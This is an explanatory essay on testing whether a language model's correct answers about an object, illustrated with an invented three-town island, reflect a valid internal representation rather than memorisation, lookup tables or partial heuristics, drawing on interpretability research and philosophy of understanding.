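# Testing whether a model's stated knowledge of an object reflects a valid internal representation of it

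## How a model can be right about an object without representing it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and produce true sentences about cities, chess positions, rhyme schemes and many other things. A model may produce a true sentence by repeating something from the text it learned from, or by computing it from something inside the model that is organised like the city or the chess position. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by asking related questions, checking whether a model can apply the definitions it gives, reconstructing the world that its answers imply, and examining and altering the numbers inside it.

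### From text to activations to the next word

The program first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for the last word of "the distance from A to B is" can include information from the lists for "A" and "B". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, models often retrieve facts in their MLPs.

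Both parts add their results to the running list. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list going into layer $\ell$, the list coming out is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the list after the attention part has made its addition. After the last layer the program converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one ("3", say), attaches it to the text and starts again.

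A model's weights are the numbers that fix what each layer does. They start out random, and training on an enormous amount of text adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Nobody writes them by hand; Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes models as learning "their own strategies to solve problems" during training. The activations, including all the $h$'s above, are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. A fact about a town that the model learned in training is therefore stored in the weights, and the computation can bring it into the activations only once a question about the town arrives. A fact that the user types into the question goes directly into the activations and doesn't change the weights.

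Researchers are less sure where in the weights a fact is stored. On a common account, the MLPs store facts as key-value pairs, in which the key matches the question and the value holds the answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a different arrangement in a small transformer that had memorised random facts. The embeddings held the facts, and the MLP only selected the one that the question called for. When the researchers put in suitable new embeddings and left the MLP frozen, it worked on an entirely new set of facts. Large models may well do some of both, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model can hold the same information in many places.

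The *target* is the object, concept or domain being tested, such as a city or a board position. *Stated knowledge* is what the model asserts about the target when asked. An *internal representation* is a pattern in the model's weights or activations that carries information about the target. *Scope* is the set of questions or situations that a claim of understanding covers. Scope matters because evidence for a narrow claim, such as "it understands the distances between these three towns", may give almost no support to a much broader one, such as "it understands the geography of this island".

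### An island with three towns

Suppose an invented island has three towns. In kilometres east and north of town A, A is at (0,0), B is at (3,0) and C is at (3,4). The distance from A to B is 3 km, from B to C 4 km, and from A to C, by Pythagoras, 5 km. Asked about the island, a model correctly answers, "B is 3 km from A". At least four different things inside the model could have produced that answer.

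A model may correctly state the distance from A to B because its training text contained the sentence "B is 3 km from A" and it has memorised it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as near-exact retrieval of a sequence of tokens that typically survives only small changes of wording. Models can memorise whole books, but the amount they memorise varies from book to book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the recovery of two entire novels, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that the models it tested had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of *Orlando*.

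The model could also store only a table of distances: AB 3, BC 4, AC 5. Unlike a sentence, a table entry has no particular wording. Researchers call this associative memory. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) write the strength of the link between two items $u$ and $v$ in such a memory as $\Phi(u)^T W \Phi(v)$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the embedding of $u$, an arbitrary label, and the matrix $W$ stores all the pairs that occurred in training. The embedding of B alone contains no information about where B is. According to *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026), such a lookup is often enough to explain everything a model does with unrelated facts.

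A third possibility is that the model has learned a set of partial rules. Suppose the island has a coast road and an inland road, and the model has learned that neighbouring towns are 3 km apart on the coast road and 4 km apart on the inland road, and that for any other pair the distance is the sum of the stretches in between. A and B are neighbours on the coast road, so its answer is right. Something similar happens in arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how several language models did simple sums. It found many neurons that each implemented a crude heuristic, for instance by becoming active when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. Together, these heuristics accounted for most of the models' accuracy, and the paper found neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers.

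Finally, the model could have a map: the three pairs of coordinates, together with a way of computing the distance

$$d = \sqrt{(x_2-x_1)^2 + (y_2-y_1)^2}.$$

A model can calculate accurately with coordinates without reliably knowing which places they refer to. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them from 2025, on both abilities. GPT-5.1 computed the distance between two pairs of coordinates with an average error of 0.1%, but when the models were given one pair and asked which city lies there, the best of the 14 was right 23% of the time.

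Models can build an internal map without being shown one. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on geometric problems about 5,075 real cities, such as "what is the distance between these two?". The cities appeared only as code numbers in the answers to these problems, and the training data contained no coordinates. For most of the tasks, Park could still recover the cities' coordinates from the trained network with a simple linear formula.

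### Which questions separate the four

Asking again how far B is from A doesn't help distinguish the four sources, since they all give 3, but other questions do. In the table below, D is a new town, and the question includes the fact that D lies 4 km north of A.

| Question | Memorised sentence | Table of distances | Partial rules | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far is B from A? | 3 km | 3 km | 3 km | 3 km |
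| The same, in very different words | may fail | 3 km | 3 km | 3 km |
| How far is C from A? | nothing to go on | 5 km | 7 km | 5 km |
| In which direction is C from A? | nothing to go on | nothing to go on | nothing to go on | about 37° east of north |
| How far is D from B? | nothing to go on | nothing to go on | 7 km | 5 km |

Even when a language model has no information to base an answer on, it will usually produce a number, and occasionally the number will be right.

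Rewording a question helps detect answers that depend on a memorised sentence. A complementary test keeps most of the wording but changes the meaning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model answering from memory tends to repeat its answer when a small edit has made it wrong, and may fail to give that answer when a paraphrase has left it right. "Suppose B stood 1 km further east; how far would it be from A?" is a poor question because a model can pass by adding 1 to 3. Asking for the distance from the shifted B to C is better, because the answer is $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.1 km, which no simple adjustment of the old 4 gives.

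Asking a question in reverse is a weaker test of a model's internal representation than it seems. "A is 3 km from B" follows from "B is 3 km from A", yet models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to produce it in the other. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that fix this failure. On the simplest of their four benchmarks, accuracy on the reversed question rose from almost zero to about 100%. But the retrained models still appeared to store the two directions separately, with no more connection between them than between two different facts. The analysis covered only linear connections, so a subtler link remains possible. A model that answers the reversed question correctly may therefore have memorised each direction as a separate fact.

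Asking for the distance from A to C reveals the error in the partial rules, which give 7 km instead of 5 km, but the table answers correctly because 5 km is one of its entries. More generally, no question about the distance between two listed towns can distinguish a complete, correct table from a map.

Many questions that seem to be about layout also fail to distinguish a model with a map from one with only a table of distances. For example, the table is enough to work out that the corner at B is a right angle, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. A full table of distances contains nearly the whole map, which can be recovered by multidimensional scaling, a technique from the 1960s. *Learning Effects in Concept Association* (2026) demonstrates this using only the straight-line distances between 20 Brazilian state capitals. The result was a recognisable map of Brazil that needed only turning and resizing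 to match the real one. However, the distances don't determine direction. The table is exactly the same whether C is at (3,4) or (3,−4), and it stays the same if the entire island is turned on its side. The question about direction therefore separates the map from the table, but the question about the right angle doesn't, at least if the model can do the geometry.

Of these questions, the one about the new town is the most revealing when the model gets it right, because map-like storage makes it easy to work out relations that never occurred in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had transformers memorise every link of a large network in which many paths of equal length fan out from one root. They also trained the models on complete paths to some of the endpoints, then asked for the paths to the others. The models succeeded even on massive networks, although chaining one lookup after another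 should be extremely hard to learn under those conditions. The embeddings reflected how far apart any two points were in the network, including points that had never appeared together. However, the researchers describe this geometric kind of memory as approximate, whereas they describe lookup as exact.

A wrong answer about the new town is much harder to interpret. Park took a model that had a good map of its 5,075 cities and trained it further on 100 invented ones in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. When the new training data gave only distances, the model could use the Atlantis cities only for distance questions. When the data gave angles, the other tasks benefited too. So a model can have a map and still fail to put a new town on it. Wrong answers about places in the original training data can also mislead. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined a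 model of Manhattan taxi rides whose illegal turns had seemed to prove that its map was incoherent. The study found that the map was accurate and that most of the mistakes came from errors in tracking the model's position on it.

Questions alone cannot rule out a lookup table, because any finite list of questions has a table that answers it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. A table becomes implausible when it would have to be much larger than a map. For the three towns on the little island, the table is smaller, since it needs three distances and a map needs six coordinates. For Park's 5,075 cities, a table needs almost 12.9 million distances and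 a map only 10,150 coordinates. But size only makes a table less likely, and even that argument is weak, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues found map-like storage where a lookup would have been just as compact.

### Information in the network and information the network uses

Looking inside the model only partly solves the problem, because information can be *encoded* in its activations without being *used* to produce the answer. Suppose that whenever the model processes the name "B", a researcher can read the coordinates (3,0) from its activations, but the answer "3 km" comes from the memorised sentence. If somebody changed the coordinates to (6,0), the model would still answer "3 km".

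Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Representation with a Capital 'r'*, distinguish a small-r representation, which merely encodes something, from a capital-R Representation, which has a function in the system. Barez and colleagues use "leftover" for information that earlier processing has produced but no later layer uses. This is a practical problem because researchers can read properties out of a model with high accuracy even when the model's task does not require them, as Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 (recounted in *Before the Choice*, 2026). *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found a spatial case in language models. A linear readout recovered up to about 40% of the variation in the spatial quantities the tasks depended on, but this information was fragmented and "weakly integrated into decision-making".

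Multidimensional scaling can extract a map from the table of distances, so in a sense the table encodes the map, except for its orientation. But a model that only looks up entries in the table never computes with positions. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues more generally that one can find structural matches between a network and some part of the world nearly anywhere, given enough freedom in pairing things up. A match starts to count as representation when the system uses it and succeeds at a task because of it. Testing for this requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the answers, as well as reading the activations.

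### Whether to trust the next answer

How the model arrived at "3 km" matters only to someone who will also ask it about other distances. If the answer came from a memorised sentence, its being right is evidence about that sentence and very little else. If it came from a table, one correct entry is some evidence that the table's source is good, but the entry for A and C could still be wrong or missing. If it came from a partial rule, even a long run of correct answers can mislead, because the rule can work for many neighbouring towns and then give 7 km when the true distance is 5 km.

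A correct answer justifies more, but still limited, trust when it comes from a map. If the model calculates the distance from the coordinates of A and B, a correct answer supports both positions, which the model also uses in every other answer about either town. It is not evidence about C's position. A map with C at (3,5) still puts B 3 km from A, but gives the wrong distances from C to A and B.

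*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions to which the familiar answer no longer applied. For each standard deviation increase in how well a model could recite a riddle, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the originals and fell by 24% on the altered versions. Judging the models by the originals would therefore have meant trusting them most on the riddles whose altered versions they were most likely to fail.

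People do judge this way. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected data on how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its likely performance on others. These generalisations were predictable but poorly matched what the models could do. Where mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable models could perform worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

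## Understanding as a representation that passes tests

A single correct answer doesn't show how a model produced it. Under one proposal, a system understands a target, within a scope, to the degree that it has a representation of the target that passes tests of validity. A representation is *valid* if it is accurate, it matches the target's structure within that scope, and the system uses it to produce its answers.

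On the island, a model understands the distances between towns A, B and C if it holds something equivalent to the coordinates (0,0), (3,0) and (3,4), and answers "5 km" when asked how far A is from C because it computed the distance from them. This doesn't show that it understands the island's harbours or history, which are outside the scope. Understanding can also be partial, as when a model places A and B correctly but C a kilometre too far north.

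The phrase "passes tests" makes sense only as a description of how an observer finds out whether a model understands something. If passing were all there is to understanding, a model could lose its understanding just because someone thought of a harder question. Validity is a property of the representation, and any particular test of it can give the wrong result.

### Related accounts

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the nearest recent equivalent in philosophy. On this account, a system understands a property of a target to the extent that it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable "bridge principles" connect parts of the model to parts of the target, and the system can use the model to derive the property. On the island, the bridge principles are whatever leads from the word "B" to the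 coordinates (3,0), and from the computed number 5 to the words "5 km". They must be in place before anyone asks a question and work without outside help. If a researcher finds the coordinates in a system's activations and calculates the distance herself, she has evidence that the system contains the coordinates, but not that it can use them to derive the distance.

Freeborn defines memorisation through compression. Let $D$ be the data, $H$ a hypothesis about them, and $L$ the number of bits it takes to write something down in the most economical code. The hypothesis has found a pattern only if

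$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

that is, if stating the pattern and then whatever it leaves unexplained takes less room than listing the data. A map of thousands of cities easily meets this condition. A table of their distances is the list itself, which makes it the limiting case of no compression and, for Freeborn, no understanding.

Compression alone isn't enough, because a compact rule can latch onto something that merely accompanies the property of interest. The road rules from the island are compact, and they put C 7 km from A. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test: a system's prediction should stay roughly the same when somebody changes features of the situation that don't matter to the property. Suppose the islanders extend the inland road so that it runs straight from A to C. The towns haven't moved, so a map still gives 5 km, but the road rules now treat A and C as neighbours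 and give 4 km. (If the target had been the length of the drive by way of B, 7 km would have been right before the roadworks. A claim of understanding has to name its target precisely.)

Freeborn also treats understanding as a matter of degree. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had excellent records of Mars's past positions and could predict its position by interpolating between them. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force.

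The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld gave an earlier, related account in 2013, in which understanding something means having a representation of it that one could mentally manipulate in useful ways. Someone who understands the island can imagine moving B a kilometre east and work out how far it would then be from C. Wilkenfeld's criterion is practical effect, while the present proposal uses validity. A representation that is badly wrong in some respect but serves its owner well would therefore do better on Wilkenfeld's account.

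In AI research, Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, described understanding as having models that capture a phenomenon's relations, both among its own parts and with other things. A system may represent one set without the other, such as how the three towns lie but not which mainland port is nearest. They proposed testing whether a system can make predictions about the phenomenon, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it. For the island, a tester might ask for the distance from B to a new town, ask which town should house a depot that must be within 4 km of both the others (B), ask why C is 5 km from A and not 7, and ask for a drawing of the island. They warn that failure is ambiguous, because a system with very accurate models may still be bad at the kind of reasoning a test demands, such as working backwards from effects to causes.

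Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, set a stricter condition on what counts as a representation. They argue that the system must be able to find out that it was wrong. Smoke carries information about fire and the intestines respond to food, but neither meets this condition. Someone who takes a rope for a snake does meet it, because they expect the rope to move or bite and can notice when it does neither. They argue that feed-forward networks, in which information runs once from input to output, have no such expectations. If such a network classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it has correctly detected wrinkles and had no further expectation that could turn out to be false.

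The proposal requires less, only that a tester can find the representation wrong, but their condition suggests a good test. A model that places C at (3,5) should give its distance from A as about 5.8 km. The tester can say that a surveyor has measured 5 km, then check whether the model revises C's position or accepts the new figure but still gives the old distance from C to B. A language model's earlier output becomes part of its input as it writes, so it has at least the opportunity to encounter such a conflict, which a single pass through a network does not provide.

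### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Many researchers would reject the proposal because they mean something else by understanding. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort accounts of understanding into two families. *Model-based* accounts hold that understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as a representation of the target, while *ability-based* accounts hold that it consists in what the system can do. Either kind can also require that the representation or ability have the right causal history, or that the system have certain experiences. The proposal is model-based, but it also requires that the system be able to use its representation to answer questions.

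Chen and colleagues compare the accounts using two invented systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a list of observed distances for particular times. EQUATION computes

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2,$$

where $g$ is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so it predicts 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The formula ignores air resistance, and for times on the list LOOK-UP can therefore be closer to what really happens. On one assessment LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%.

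If understanding consists of performing well on the assessment, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands them better because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP's list represents this implicitly at best. On this account, the scores are only evidence about what is inside the two systems, and in this case they are misleading.

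Someone who holds an ability-based account can look beyond the score, though. When asked about a fall of 2.5 seconds, which isn't on the list, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer. If the ability that matters is generalising to new cases, EQUATION understands more on this account too. The two accounts then agree about which system understands more but disagree about why. The ability-based account treats success on the new case as part of what understanding is, while the other treats it as a sign that the system contains a formula.

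Requiring a causal history of experience complicates the comparison between LOOK-UP and EQUATION and does not readily settle whether either system understands gravity. If LOOK-UP's entries come from actual measurements, it has a direct connection to real objects falling through real air. Chen and colleagues think this connection supports only a narrow claim, and certainly not that LOOK-UP understands gravity. They leave EQUATION's history unspecified but suggest that measurements must have shaped it at some point.

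The two percentages are stipulated, and with real systems such figures would depend heavily on how answers are marked. An examiner who accepts only answers within 1% of the measured distance will fail a formula that ignores air resistance much more often than an examiner who accepts answers within 10%. Under the proposal, the verdict also depends on the range of cases considered. EQUATION has a valid representation of how compact, heavy objects fall over short distances, but not of how feathers fall. LOOK-UP would also fail on feathers unless its list includes measurements of a falling feather.

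Claims about understanding also depend on which system is meant. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model on its own, the same model with access to tools, and the model and its tools as a unit. A model that consults an online map can answer every question about the island, but the valid representation may be in the map service. Anyone describing what the model understands should at least state whether it had access to the map. Freeborn draws the boundary similarly and often attributes understanding to the whole deployed pipeline rather than to the network alone.

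### Turning "valid" into conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer the most usable conditions, although they devised them for belief, which is narrower than understanding. They define a belief as an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four standards for judging whether a pattern inside a language model counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees, and none is enough on its own.

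Accuracy means that the tags are mostly right on questions where the tester knows the answer and the model should. For the island, the model should tag "B is 3 km from A" as true and "C is 7 km from A" as false, and its coordinates for the towns should be close to the real ones. Tags can be accurate without tracking truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined a method that picked out true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from a model's activations with more than 80% accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The method had found something that correlated with truth only when all the sentences were affirmative. Such coincidences are even more likely with only three towns. If A has no church and B and C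 have three each, an internal count of churches exactly matches the towns' east coordinates, 0, 3 and 3.

A coherent representation assigns a claim the same truth value however it is worded, and the opposite value to its negation. It should also be consistent across combined claims such as "B is 3 km from A and C is 4 km from B". A tester can check this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a model shouldn't rate both as likely. However, false claims can also be coherent. If a model places C at (3,5), the distances are 3, 5 and about 5.8 km, which form a possible triangle even though two of them are wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a representation of what most Westerners believe, rather than of what is true, can also satisfy coherence tests. Testers shouldn't demand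 perfect coherence either, because people don't automatically make all the facts in their heads cohere, as a comment on *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things", What Do I Mean By That?* (2025) observes.

Uniformity requires a model to use the same code across subjects. Suppose a model stores coastal towns as kilometres east and north of A, and inland towns as a distance and a compass direction. A researcher who has learned to read the first code will misread the second. There is some evidence that models encode truth in more than one way. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which one pattern marked true statements about cities and a different one marked true negated statements about them. But it is hard to see why understanding should require uniformity, since a model that converted correctly between its two codes would answer every question about the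 island as well as a model with one. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic, and it is better seen as a condition on how far a tester may generalise from the towns she has checked to the rest.

Use is the requirement that the model draw on the representation when it produces text. If we change the stored position of B from (3,0) to (6,0), the model's answers should put B 6 km from A and 5 km from C. The second answer is more convincing because it depends on the positions of both B and C. Use is harder to test for beliefs in general, because nobody has a full account of what else affects a model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein note that accurate beliefs help a model that is trying to deceive just as much as one that is trying to tell the truth, and the two will write very different things.

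For understanding an object, these standards leave a gap. A model could tag every sentence about the three towns correctly, coherently and in one code, and use the tags in its answers, while getting all of them from a table of distances. What is missing is the match in structure, which Freeborn describes as a mapping that preserves the relations relevant to the property. Write $r(X)$ for the model's internal state for town $X$. Then there should be a single procedure $f$ such that

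$$f\big(r(X), r(Y)\big) = d(X, Y)$$

for every pair of towns in the scope. A table satisfies even this if $f$ is allowed to be the table. The condition has teeth only if the same $f$ also gives the right distance for a town that the model hears of after it has learned $f$, as with the new town 4 km north of A.

### Whether ability is enough

Some philosophers think we can judge whether a system understands something without examining its internals. Chen and colleagues trace this view to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word could be identified with its use, and to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it can't tell it from a human. On this view, a system that can answer any question about the island understands the island, whether or not its activations contain a map.

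Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that behaviour can't settle whether a model understands. The paper criticises a 2023 Microsoft study, which drew on tests that psychologists use with people and animals and concluded from GPT-4's answers to a wide range of problems that the model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that such tests depend on background knowledge. When a child passes one, we already have good reason to think that the child's brain works much like an adult's. A language model was trained on a vast amount of internet text and isn't similar to us in that way, so the same pass supports a weaker conclusion.

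Grzankowski also argues that something can mimic understanding without having it. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages, and the people outside believe a Chinese speaker wrote the replies. Searle concluded that nobody in the room understands Chinese; a common reply is that the person and the instructions together understand it. Ned Block's example, Blockhead, is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its next line. It avoids the confusion that the person in Searle's example can cause.

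Blockhead is a good argument against *defining* understanding by behaviour, because it would behave impeccably and understand nothing. It is a much weaker argument against treating behaviour as evidence of understanding. If every turn allowed only 1,000 sensible continuations, a list of all 30-turn conversations would need $10^{90}$ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A system that holds a long, good conversation in practice must therefore be using something other than a complete list of conversations.

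Real mimics are simpler and can handle fewer questions. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Investigators varied who was present, whether Hans wore blinders and whether the questioner knew the answer, and found that he was responding to cues from the people around him. Grzankowski acknowledges that they learned this from behaviour. Better questions can therefore expose a particular mimic, provided someone suspects how it works.

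Looking inside a model can reveal a method nobody suspected. Grzankowski discusses a study by Wang and colleagues of the language model GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives milk to someone not yet named, the model supplied "Mary". A person might choose "Mary" by knowing that people don't usually give things to themselves. The researchers traced the model's answer to a mechanism that finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. This mechanism works well for sentences of this form, but it doesn't involve anything about giving.

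Two systems can also behave identically but differ importantly in what they represent. Grzankowski imagines two models that screen mortgage applications and reject every Hispanic American applicant. One responds to a bizarre and financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with ethnicity, while the other represents ethnicity and uses it. A bank should switch off both, but only the second has, in Grzankowski's words, implemented "bigotry and racism".

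### Idle and idealised representations

A system may also have a correct representation that it does not use. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, and the requirement that the system use its representation excludes the case. *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024) similarly holds that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain its behavior.

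Titus then argues that language models fail the condition. Training rewards them for predicting words, and where words occur is strongly correlated with what they mean. A model sensitive only to where words occur will therefore produce meaningful text without being sensitive to meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the inference from what a model is trained to do to how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth about many things as a result. A model trained to predict words might likewise come to track the truth because doing so helps with prediction.

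Grzankowski explains what this would involve with an idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A state that reliably indicates some feature of the world comes to represent that feature when the system comes to use the state to control behaviour *because* it indicates the feature. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature, and an engineer wired the strip to the boiler for that reason. In an animal or a neural network, learning can make this kind of connection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models already meet this condition and four others drawn from the main theories of representation. Two of those four are that the internal states cause the output and that their structure mirrors what they stand for.

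The better explanation of what a given model does can differ from one question to the next. Word patterns explain "B is 3 km from A" if the sentence was in the training text, but they are much less help in explaining a correct distance to a town that first appeared in the question. Titus accepts that experiments which trace causes inside a network are a promising way to decide between the explanations, but found the evidence available in 2023 unconvincing. The two sides disagree about what the models contain, and both could accept the proposal.

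Useful falsehoods pose a different problem. EQUATION leaves out the air, physicists reason about frictionless planes, and both seem to help people understand things. Philosophers disagree about why. Some say that understanding doesn't require accurate representations, while others say that an idealisation helps only through its accurate parts. Freeborn takes the first view and requires only that a model be adequate for its purpose, which includes making sufficiently accurate predictions.

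The proposal can accommodate idealisations through scope and tolerance. The island's map treats the Earth as flat. Over 5 km, the straight line it assumes is about a tenth of a millimetre shorter than the route over the curved ground, which is too small a difference for a traveller to notice. Over 5,000 km the difference is about 130 km, so a flat map is valid for the island but not for an ocean. Scope and tolerance have to be fixed before the test, because otherwise a tester could make any representation pass by shrinking the scope afterwards until only the correct answers remain.

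### The connection to the object

A language model trained only on text has never observed the things the text describes. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this problem in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in one castaway's place, but it has never seen a coconut and doesn't know that the signal "coconut" refers to one.

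Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem, distinguishes between connecting words to things through experience (direct grounding) and through description (indirect grounding). In *Vector Grounding?* Harnad argues that people can learn a new word from a description only because enough of their other words are grounded directly. Without direct grounding, each definition would lead only to more words.

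Others treat the connection as a matter of degree. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* describes a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an untranslated Minoan script. The encyclopaedia is almost useless on its own, but one short text in both Linear A and English, just long enough to let a reader decipher the script, would make all of it readable. Similarly, the true positions of three towns on the island that don't lie in a line are enough to place and orient a map recovered from a table of distances, even if the map has thousands of places on it. Harnad would presumably answer that coordinates typed into a prompt are more symbols, and that the connection still requires some experience.

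Defenders of language models argue that a model's words already refer to real things. As Chen and colleagues describe the argument, people today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers and writers links them to him, and a model trained on those writers' texts belongs to the same chain. Critics answer that the chain isn't enough without senses, or without an intention to communicate.

A tester can set much of this aside when predicting whether a model's next answer about the island will be right, because she supplies her own connection by comparing the answers with the island. But if understanding does require a particular history, no test of the model can establish that it understands. Suppose there were a second, identical island that no writer had ever visited. The model's representation would fit both islands equally well, and neither its answers nor its activations could show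 that it was about the first. Chen and colleagues make the same point with an AI therapist that has treated a patient called Alex, but would be in the same state if it had instead treated a different, very similar Alex. One would have to check the records to find out which Alex the therapist understands.

Experience is a harder problem because there is no accepted way to measure it. Its relevance also depends on what is being understood. Understanding somebody's grief plausibly requires knowing what grief feels like, whereas knowing the way from A to C is much less likely to require any feeling.

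### Whether the dispute is about a word

People who disagree about whether models understand things may just be using the word differently. *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute* separates several claims that are often all called understanding. One is that a model's weights encode an algorithmic representation of a particular thing. Another is that they encode a much more general reasoning ability that can model that thing and many others. Someone who affirms the first claim and someone who denies the second may not disagree at all.

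Much of this is true. Keyon Vafa, who studies how to test models for such representations, says in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that "there's definitely no consensus" on what understanding would mean. Freeborn offers a definition as a working tool and doesn't claim to capture the word's ordinary meaning. The present proposal is best read the same way. It covers the first claim in the post, adds the requirement that the model use the representation, and leaves general reasoning ability aside.

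What is inside a model doesn't depend on which definition we choose. Two people who agree on the scope, the tolerance and the conditions can still disagree about whether a particular model has the positions of the three towns and computes distances from them, and one of them will be wrong. There are also reasons to choose one definition over another. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may be what matters most in a tool, while someone who studies a chess program to learn new strategies has reason to care what is inside it.

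## Asking related questions and checking that the answers fit together

After one correct answer about the island, a tester can ask more questions. If she has a reliable map, she can estimate how much of the scope the model gets right by counting its correct answers. If she has no map, she can still check whether the answers could all be true of the same island. Suppose the model says that B is 3 km from A, C is 4 km from B, and C is 8 km from A. Going from A to C through B is only 7 km, and the straight-line distance can't be longer than that, so at least one answer is wrong, though she doesn't know which.

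### A pass mark and almost no ridiculous answers

For the first use, the most complete procedure is Leyton-Brown and Shoham's, in *Understanding Understanding* (2024). They judge understanding by what a system can do and see no use in looking inside it, but their procedure can also provide evidence of a valid representation.

The tester first has to define the scope as a set of questions and the probability of asking each one. "Arithmetic" is too vague, since we would judge a schoolchild and a professional mathematician by different questions. A process that generates questions is better, such as drawing two numbers below a million and one of the four basic operations. The scope should also include natural rewordings of each question.

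Each answer gets a score $S$ between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". The system understands the subject if, for a question $q$ drawn at random from the scope,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(q)] \ge PG \quad \text{and} \quad P(S(q) = 0) \le RID.$$

$PG$ is the passing grade, for example 0.7, and $RID$ is a very low limit on ridiculous answers. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It might be 0 for 1 + 1 but high for whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computing.

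The limit on ridiculous answers catches serious errors that a good average can hide. A model that puts C 4.9 km from A has made a small error, but if it puts them 4,000 km apart on an island that takes an hour to cross, its other answers about C also look doubtful, even if its average is excellent. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest choosing $RID$ so that a run of 100 questions has at most a 5% chance of producing a ridiculous answer, which allows about one such answer per 2,000 questions.

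No one can ask every question in an interesting scope, so the tester draws some at random. If a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions, she can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81. With 10,000 questions, that lower bound rises to 0.89. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend 1,000 questions to estimate the average and 10,000 to test for ridiculous answers. If a person marks each answer for $10, the larger test costs $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the developer retrains the model.

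### What 300 correct answers establish

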